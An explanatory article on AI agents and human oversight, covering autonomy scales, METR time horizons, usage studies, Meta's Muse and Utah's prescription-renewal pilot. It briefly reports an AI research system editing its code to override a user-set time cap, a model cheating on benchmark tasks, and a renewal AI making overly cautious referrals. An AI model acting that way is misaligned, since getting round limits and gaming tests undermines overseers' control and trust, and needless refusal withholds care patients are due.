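# Autonomous AI agents and human oversight

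## What an AI agent is and how it works

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions through tools. A person states what they want, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out in other software, for example by searching the web, running code, updating a customer's record or making a payment. One or more agents, together with their tools, memory, permissions and controls, make up an agentic system. These systems came into daily use in 2025 and 2026 in fields such as programming, customer service and office work. Their mistakes can alter data, delete files or spend money before anyone has read any output. Human oversight is the set of means people use to understand, watch, limit, correct and stop an agent.

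There is no generally accepted definition of "agent". The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, acknowledges this and lists features that agents commonly share. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Companies that sell agents also define them differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two of their definitions. OpenAI's wording emphasises that the system accomplishes tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's emphasises that a language model directs its own process and tool use. A rigid pipeline that finishes a job unattended would arguably satisfy OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's.

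Lassiter and Bent treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree, along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (whether the system stays consistent in memory, context and intent). They also point to a practical problem with the loose vocabulary. They cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

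An AI agent chooses which steps to take and carries them out. A chatbot only answers a message with text, and a person decides what to do with the answer. A fixed script does act, but a programmer has chosen every step in advance, so an unforeseen situation will stop it or send it down the wrong branch. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes the shift to agents as a change in what people delegate. People have long delegated actions to machines, as when a navigation app finds the route, but with an agent they also delegate discretion, meaning the judgment about which procedure to follow. In practice, most business deployments combine fixed rules with some autonomy, according to IMDA.

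### The parts of an agent

A present-day agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that learns from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model interprets the goal and produces the plan. Standing written instructions set the agent's role and limits. They come from the developer, who builds the model or the agent, or from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Memory holds what the model needs beyond the current request, such as earlier exchanges with the same customer or company documents.

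A model on its own can only produce output, and tools turn that output into action. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a set format that names the tool and supplies the details. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call a scaffold, executes the request and returns the result. Some tools are narrow, such as a function that looks up one order, while others are very broad. A "computer use" agent can click and type in a browser and across a whole computer, which gives it access to nearly anything a person could reach from the same machine. Shared protocols standardise how agents communicate. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to one another.

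An agent system also includes controls and logs. IMDA distinguishes between access controls, which limit what an agent can see, use or change; guardrails, which check its behaviour before, during or after an action; and requirements for human approval. Logging produces the trace, a record of the agent's steps, tool calls and messages that people need to reconstruct what happened.

Two agents with the same model can differ greatly in their action space, which is everything an agent can do given its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far an agent decides how to reach its goal without a human. Action space and autonomy vary independently. An agent may choose all its own steps in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but be unable to affect anything outside it. An agent that follows a detailed procedure has little autonomy, but if it has write access to a payment system, it can do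 real damage with one wrong figure.

### One delivery, step by step

Suppose a furniture shop has promised to deliver a table to a customer on Thursday, and the haulier reports that its lorry has broken down. A dispatcher gives the shop's agent the goal of rebooking the delivery and letting the customer know. The agent can read order records, query and book two hauliers, and send e-mail.

The model begins by interpreting the goal. The dispatcher did not say whether the new date should be the earliest or the cheapest, and the agent chooses the earliest. It then breaks the goal into steps: looking up the order, asking the usual haulier for free slots, booking one, cancelling the old booking and writing to the customer. Nobody prescribed that sequence either, though it affects the outcome, and a clerk might have phoned the customer before booking anything.

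The agent then makes a tool call to query the usual haulier, which has nothing available before Wednesday of the following week. A script might have booked Wednesday or halted with an error. The agent revises its plan and queries the second haulier, which offers Saturday for a surcharge of £40. The dispatcher never mentioned money, so the agent decides on its own that a booking four days earlier is worth £40. The order record also contains a year-old note that the customer is away at weekends. The agent treats the note as out of date, books Saturday and cancels the old booking.

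An agent keeps calling tools, reading the results and revising its plan until the model judges the goal complete, because nobody has specified in advance where it should stop. An agent rebooking a table delivery, for example, might stop after e-mailing the customer the new date, without waiting to hear whether anyone will be at home. Its closing message, "Delivery rebooked for Saturday, customer informed", would be accurate, but the table could still be returned if nobody is there to receive it.

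Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does. Failures can occur when the model turns the goal into a plan (it misreads the user's intention or makes a wrong assumption) and when the agent carries out the plan (a tool fails or context is lost). They give an example from 2024, when Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system for automating research. Users could cap an experiment's running time, but the system had the means to get round the cap. When experiments ran over, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster.

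### In the loop and on the loop

A person can be involved at any of these points in the delivery case. With a human in the loop, the agent cannot take a given action until a person approves it. The shop might set an approval checkpoint, where the agent must stop and wait, just before any booking. The dispatcher then sees the Saturday slot and the £40 on her screen, and the agent doesn't book until she approves. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The dispatcher might follow thirty deliveries at once on a list and step in when one looks odd.

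If the dispatcher isn't paying attention, the table is delayed when a human is in the loop, but it still goes out on Saturday when a human is on the loop. How much this matters depends on reversibility, which is whether someone can undo the effect of an action and how much effort or money that takes. The dispatcher can still cancel a booking that has free cancellation, but can't take back an e-mail that has reached the customer's inbox.

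Many arrangements fall between these two. IMDA describes one in which the agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a preset amount. If that amount were £50, the surcharge would go through without anyone seeing it.

Neither arrangement guarantees that the person can judge the agent's actions. The approval screen in the shop shows a date and a price, but it shows the note about weekends only if somebody designed it to. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that they were always in control, because the system asks permission before consequential actions and the user can interrupt at any time. Passi and Singh object that intervention is the last of four conditions. Users first need adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of what it is doing, and meaningful control over its behaviour. Being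 able to interrupt is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to do it. But a dispatcher who had to check every query and lookup would save little time by using an agent.

### How long a task an agent can complete

The amount of work that an agent can finish correctly by itself has grown quickly, and the best-known measure of it comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which an agent should succeed at a stated rate. To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest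 form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 0.8.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. To succeed 80% of the time rather than 50%, it therefore needs tasks about a tenth as long. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and the result would be sensitive to small choices of method.

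An agent's time horizon measures the length of tasks it can complete by how long they take people, not by how long the agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so they are closer to a new freelancer's pace than an experienced employee's. A 50% horizon describes success across many tasks, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor would benefit greatly from knowing which tasks belong to which third, but cannot work this out from the horizon alone.

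As of August 2026, the newest entry on METR's page was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on 8 May with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, puts the same model at 4 hours on the 80% chart. With the May entry, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Metavert also reports that in June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and METR did not endorse any of these figures.

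Outside analysts have since tested the method. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous LessWrong forum post, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time of the horizon, which recent estimates put at around four months, changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain than the doubling time. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

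METR has responded by building harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents a new round of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

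Results from ordinary work are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, from March to October 2026, the share of the company's own research tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. That would put the 50% horizon for this work at around two hours. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He concludes that the famous charts are wrong. This is too strong a criticism of METR, which already warns on its page that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that its human times come from newcomers. Still, it is a fair warning to anyone who reads a 16-hour horizon as two days of dependable labour. Success rates also vary by type of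 task within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models.

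## How much autonomy an agent has, and how it is measured

METR's time horizon measures capability, which is what an agent could do if nobody restricted it. Whoever deploys the agent sets its action space and autonomy, and can change both without changing the model. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which has far more autonomy when it runs without permission prompts than when it asks before each command, even though its tools are the same.

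Suppose an accounts department runs two agents on the same model. One works unsupervised every night. It reads invoices and contracts, chooses which ones to compare, and lists suspected double payments, but it cannot change records or send anything. The other prepares payments to suppliers, and a clerk approves each one. If the night agent misreads half the invoices, the staff lose a morning checking a bad list. If the payment agent accepts a fraudster's bank details as a supplier's, and the clerk misses the error on her fortieth approval of the day, the money may be lost for good. The payment agent can do more harm despite closer supervision, because preventing a bad payment depends on the clerk's attention.

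Read-only access is less safe if the agent can pass on what it reads. For example, an agent that can read confidential contracts and open web pages could leak the contracts by including their text in a request to a website.

Action spaces appear to be growing. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol between November 2024 and February 2026, and used a language model to sort them into tools for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something outside the agent). Human checkers agreed with the model on 81% of the tools they labelled. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads, mostly because of general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. But people may download tools without using them, and software work accounts for about 90% of the downloads, so the figures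 mainly reflect what programmers are trying out.

### Five levels, by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision. It defines autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that the levels do not depend on capability, the paper describes the same job, a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, at all five levels with the same model, tools and environment.

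At level 1, the user is an operator. She plans the work and does most of it, and the agent helps when she calls on it. It suggests search terms when she opens a search engine, summarises a document at her request and offers to complete her code when she starts to analyse data. It may propose an action, but it does not carry it out until she agrees.

At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it directly, assigning the reading to the agent and keeping the hypotheses and data analysis for herself. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells her, and she lets it skip the article. If it starts citing papers that do not exist, she can take over its work.

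At level 3, the agent leads and she is a consultant. It plans the whole project and asks for her opinion along the way, for example on which literature to examine more closely. She can pause it and request changes, such as leaving out quantitative data until she has seen the research questions. She may be unable to edit its output or take over from it.

At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows her its plan for information only and chooses the sources and datasets itself. It asks for her help when it is stuck, for example because it needs a password, and for her consent when an action is consequential enough to require it. Before writing the report, it proposes a short document in bullet points and asks her to confirm. At level 3 it might instead have asked her what she wanted from the report.

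At level 5 she is an observer. The agent turns her original request into a finished report with code and figures. She can read its activity log and shut it down, but she cannot steer it.

Feng and his co-authors match the level to the task and do not treat a higher level as better. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for jobs with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They see a case for level 5 where the agent works in a sealed environment, or where a person's input would make the result worse.

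Many commercial products span several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents usually reached levels 3 to 5 once a company had deployed them, when an incoming e-mail or a database change could trigger them. ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to level 4, and Staufer, Feng and colleagues warn that its users may not anticipate which request will lead to a real action. They worked from public documents and did not test the agents, so their ratings describe how developers present the products.

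### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A third party, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, could issue them. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. A certificate would hold only for a particular model, set of tools and environment. A developer who gave the agent a new tool for changing a database would have to renew the certificate, though the certifier could handle minor updates faster.

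One proposed way to measure an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if its success rate reaches a threshold T, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice in the round after that, and so on until the agent reaches T, and the more help it needs, the lower its level.

This test mixes up the two properties the essay sets out to separate. An agent may fail the solo round because its developer made it wait for approval, or because it cannot finish the tasks. Raising T could move an agent down a level even if its design stayed the same. A certifier would have to record why the agent needed help as well as how much.

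Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the levels alone are also a poor guide to risk. They compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a person's approval to do so. A safety test that only lets agents work without a person would rate the second agent as less dangerous, but if approval takes only one click, the risks are similar.

### Separating capability from permission

Some scales for agents borrow from the levels of driving automation published by SAE, a society of automotive engineers. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *Separating Capability from Permission* that such scales conflate what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. Their alternative, developed at the oil company ExxonMobil, rates the two on separate scales. They compare an agent to an employee who can do a job alone but must still ask before doing it.

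| Level | Capability (C): what the agent could do | Permission (A): what it may do | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result on request | Carry out one bounded task on request | Does the work, calling on the agent |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Recommend, but not act | Decides and acts |
| 3 | Plan and use tools for a task that a person defines | Carry out a workflow with approval, or with a way to undo or limit the harm | Supervises |
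| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Act within fixed limits, without approval of each step | Sets goals and limits |
| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt to changes | Take decisions under policies set in advance | Sets the policies |

Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which limits its permission level, so an agent at C3 can have permission up to A3. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, based on the possible impact, reversibility and who would be accountable. If it is not, they choose a lower permission level. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the application. Equally capable agents can therefore receive different permissions. For example, a programming agent that commits changes to a version-controlled repository may be given a higher level than an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant, because only the repository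 changes can be undone. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at A1 to A3.

The ExxonMobil paper criticises the five user roles because they come with no procedure for assessing capability or consequences. The criticism is fair, and the paper's own scheme supplies such a procedure, but its ceilings are harder to defend. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator and processes large volumes of sums in the background without supervision. They count it as highly autonomous, and it seems to pose little danger. The ExxonMobil ceilings would probably limit a tool this simple to A1 at most.

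The permission ladder also combines autonomy with action space, because each higher level widens the agent's scope and usually makes its actions harder to reverse. The night agent in the accounts department does not fit on the ladder because it works without approval of its steps, as at A4, but only produces advice, as at A2.

Level numbers from different schemes do not match. For example, an agent that must get approval before every payment but otherwise works alone is level 4 in the user-role scheme, because its user is an approver, while its permission is A3 in the ExxonMobil scheme. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses another scale, which classes human-in-the-loop arrangements as T2. A contract or policy that refers to "level 3 autonomy" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scale.

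### How much autonomy people grant

These scales describe what a developer or an organisation intends. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed source of evidence on what users do. It uses data from Anthropic's public API and from Claude Code. The API, through which thousands of customers connect their own software to Claude models, covers a wide variety of agents, but the researchers could see only individual tool calls and could not join them into sessions. They could see whole sessions in Claude Code, but it is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.

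One measure of autonomy in Claude Code is the length of a turn, which is how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed, and that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Data on its own staff's use of Claude Code provide some support. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

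But the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If a change in who uses the product can shorten these turns, it may also have contributed to the earlier increase. Duration is also an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

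Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action (human in the loop) to watching and stepping in (human on the loop).

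That interpretation is plausible, but the data are also consistent with others. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so automatic approval may have increased partly because users discovered the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't show how many errors users missed when they did not interrupt.

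Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the API, about 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

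The 0.8% is less reassuring than it looks, because it is a share of calls and not of tasks. If irreversible calls were spread at random, a job with 100 calls would contain at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − 0.008)^100 ≈ 0.55

Irreversible steps probably cluster in certain kinds of work. But one at the end of a long job is enough to matter, and every harmless lookup before it lowers the percentage of steps that are irreversible.

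Anthropic also had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Routine monitoring of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores support the distinction between autonomy and danger, and show that even reading data can be risky when the data are sensitive. Other scores are harder to believe, such as the 2.2 for risk given to autonomous cryptocurrency trading, half the score for displaying medical records. Anthropic could not tell whether those trades were real or simulated.

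The study covers only Anthropic's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the data, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not inspect it themselves. In validation, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the researchers treat their estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also understate involvement, because a customer may have people review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action, but it sells the agents that such a rule would slow down. Its evidence on how users supervise agents comes mainly from programming, where people can test the output before they release it.

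A newer report, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measures who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions averaged about 16 actions per prompt, and those where users made over 80% of the execution decisions averaged about eight.

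People who knew the subject well delegated more. Each prompt led to about five actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. The report leaves out non-interactive use, where an agent runs without a person in the conversation. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, and autonomy is presumably highest there.

### When the apparent level is wrong

A simpler measure is to count the checkpoints. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on agents for molecular science, defines a mandatory human-intervention rate

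R_H = N_gate / N_decision

where N_gate is the number of points at which a person must intervene and N_decision is the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. Suppose the furniture shop's agent has three consequential decisions, namely booking the new slot, cancelling the old one and writing to the customer, and the dispatcher must approve only the booking. The rate is then one third.

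The rate stays at one third even if the dispatcher approves every booking without reading it. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, when approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its configuration or the company's policy states. The paper therefore calls for evidence from the approvals themselves, including how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also describes a test in which reviewers receive proposals with material errors, while the system blocks the actions from taking effect.

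An agent can also appear autonomous when people are doing some of its work. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop, send e-mails and book travel, and soon let users ask it to phone American businesses. Two weeks after the launch, Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* that people in a call centre were making some of the calls. Gulf News' *Meta tests humans to handle some calls made through its Muse AI* says this was an internal test, switched on for about half of Meta's employees. Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse says it’s AI* reports that some testers did not know beforehand that a person would make their call. It also describes a call in which Muse got through a phone menu, waited on hold and resolved the problem without human help.

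An employee who asked Muse to make a call could receive a transcript and a summary without taking part in the call. This would look like level 5 under a definition that counts only the user's involvement, even if a contractor had held the entire conversation. The contractor did the agent's work rather than overseeing the agent, and employees worried that the arrangement could expose private information.

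Hidden human labour can also distort measures of an agent's capability. The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, which draws on internal posts seen by Reuters, quotes a Meta vice-president as saying that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, above what the AI achieved alone. She admitted that starting the test without proper disclosure had been a mistake and said the company had withdrawn the feature for now. Meta, then called Facebook, had tried something similar a decade earlier with an assistant named M. Press reports later estimated that people carried out around 70% of its tasks.

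## AI agents in healthcare

Most healthcare agents that patients meet today collect information or follow up on treatment, and a clinician still makes the medical decision. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes several that companies have deployed. K Health, an online clinic, has a chatbot that interviews patients and drafts possible diagnoses and treatments, which a licensed clinician reviews before anyone prescribes. Hippocratic AI's agents talk to patients about taking their medicines and check on them after a hospital stay. Mo, from the telehealth company Alan, answers medical questions by chat, and a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes.

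Hospitals also widely use AI for scheduling and for writing up consultations, according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, but software that only transcribes a visit is not an agent. Agents that take a full medical history and suggest diagnoses are mostly still in trials. Agents that manage heart disease are at an earlier stage. ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, has launched a programme to build them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, but patients cannot use them yet.

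### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. Doctronic, the company behind it, also runs a free health chatbot. State and federal laws do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements for the pilot, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

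*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot began with 192 drugs. Most are common long-term medicines, such as blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants and contraceptives. A few carry more risk, including apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. The list has no controlled substances, and Doctronic left out all injectables. Butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, have since been removed.

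The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out each step of a prescription renewal. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks them against Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. It then asks her what the drug is for, whether it works, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes, whether her health has changed, and whether she has had the necessary blood tests. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and she must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

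A doctor takes over when Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, when the patient's answers conflict or fall outside the guidelines, or when the drug may be harming the patient. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any time. But if the system cannot read the label or match the name on it, the patient gets only an e-mail address for technical support.

Under the agreement, doctors check less as the pilot goes on. For the first 250 patients, they review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal afterwards, and from then on they review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The state later made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move on, and the office must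 approve the move.

Even 250 reviews without a serious error would leave some doubt, because such a run would still occur about one time in twenty if the true rate of serious errors were 1.2%. The breadth of the groups also matters, because if they are as broad as the classes in the agreement's drug list, aspirin could supply most of the 250 cases in its class and apixaban only a handful.

Seven months into Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal. Early news reports had said that Utah was letting AI renew prescriptions without human oversight. Because doctors reviewed every renewal, the published results show how often they agree with the AI's recommendations, but not what happens when it acts alone.

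In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor would not approve about 65 of these, and about 22 would have neither doctor's approval.

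The 91% figure is the better guide because the second doctor saw only cases that the first had not approved, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Both figures depend on the information the AI had gathered, so a reviewer could easily miss a symptom that the AI never asked about. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has started an independent review.

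Utah set a stricter standard in another renewal pilot, with Legion Health. Doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's agreement, as signed, uses the rate at which doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum, and neither of Doctronic's published figures would meet Legion's minimums. In its application, Doctronic cited a study in which its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases. That study covered urgent care visits, not renewals, and Doctronic's two founders co-wrote it.

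The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That would save doctors' time, but some of the extra approvals would probably be wrong, and in later phases no doctor would see them before the patient got the drug.

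According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system did find potential vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them for later phases.

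The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and it warned that renewals without a proper assessment could leave patients on second-best treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor reviews every refill in the first phase. That review addresses the board's concern, but only for that phase. The board and the state have since formed a joint working group.

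Other critics doubt that renewing a prescription is as routine as it looks. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash, a clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a concern that people with substance use disorders could manipulate the system.

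Doctronic argues in its defence that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) made a similar comparison in May. It considered whether the AI should need access to a patient's health record, and looked at how much information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, since an AI that asks eight sets of questions may well be more careful than a doctor who signs a refill between appointments. But the five-month results compare the AI with doctors who were reviewing its work, so they cannot show whether it does better or worse than ordinary practice.

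### A doctor who reviews the case later

Google has tested a stricter division of labour, in which the AI interviews the patient but leaves all personal medical advice to a doctor. Vedadi and colleagues built g-AMIE, a restricted version of Google's diagnostic AI, AMIE. One agent talks with the patient. A second checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation. A third writes the medical notes, including a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later reviews the notes and draft message alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The doctor can complete this approval checkpoint whenever she has time.

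In the experiment, actors played patients in 60 scenarios by text chat. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers, like g-AMIE, had to withhold advice. Experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and another group of doctors rated the results.

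| Share of scenarios | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer gave no personal medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (scored by an AI model) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewing doctor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewing doctor's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
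| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The comparison probably underestimates the human interviewers, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. Doctors normally give advice during a consultation, and these doctors had not been trained to hold it back or to consult by text.

The results for the reviewing doctors matter more for oversight. Their review did not reliably improve the medical judgment. The doctors accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, but independent raters approved of their decisions in only half of the cases, most often objecting that they had not edited the notes appropriately. Their edits made g-AMIE's diagnosis worse in 21.7% of scenarios, about three times as often as they improved it. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the doctors and the raters had different readers in mind for the notes. The doctors were also consistently able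 to correct details that g-AMIE had made up.

Reviewing a case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. But the reviewing doctors found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote much longer notes than the human interviewers did.

### Trials with real patients

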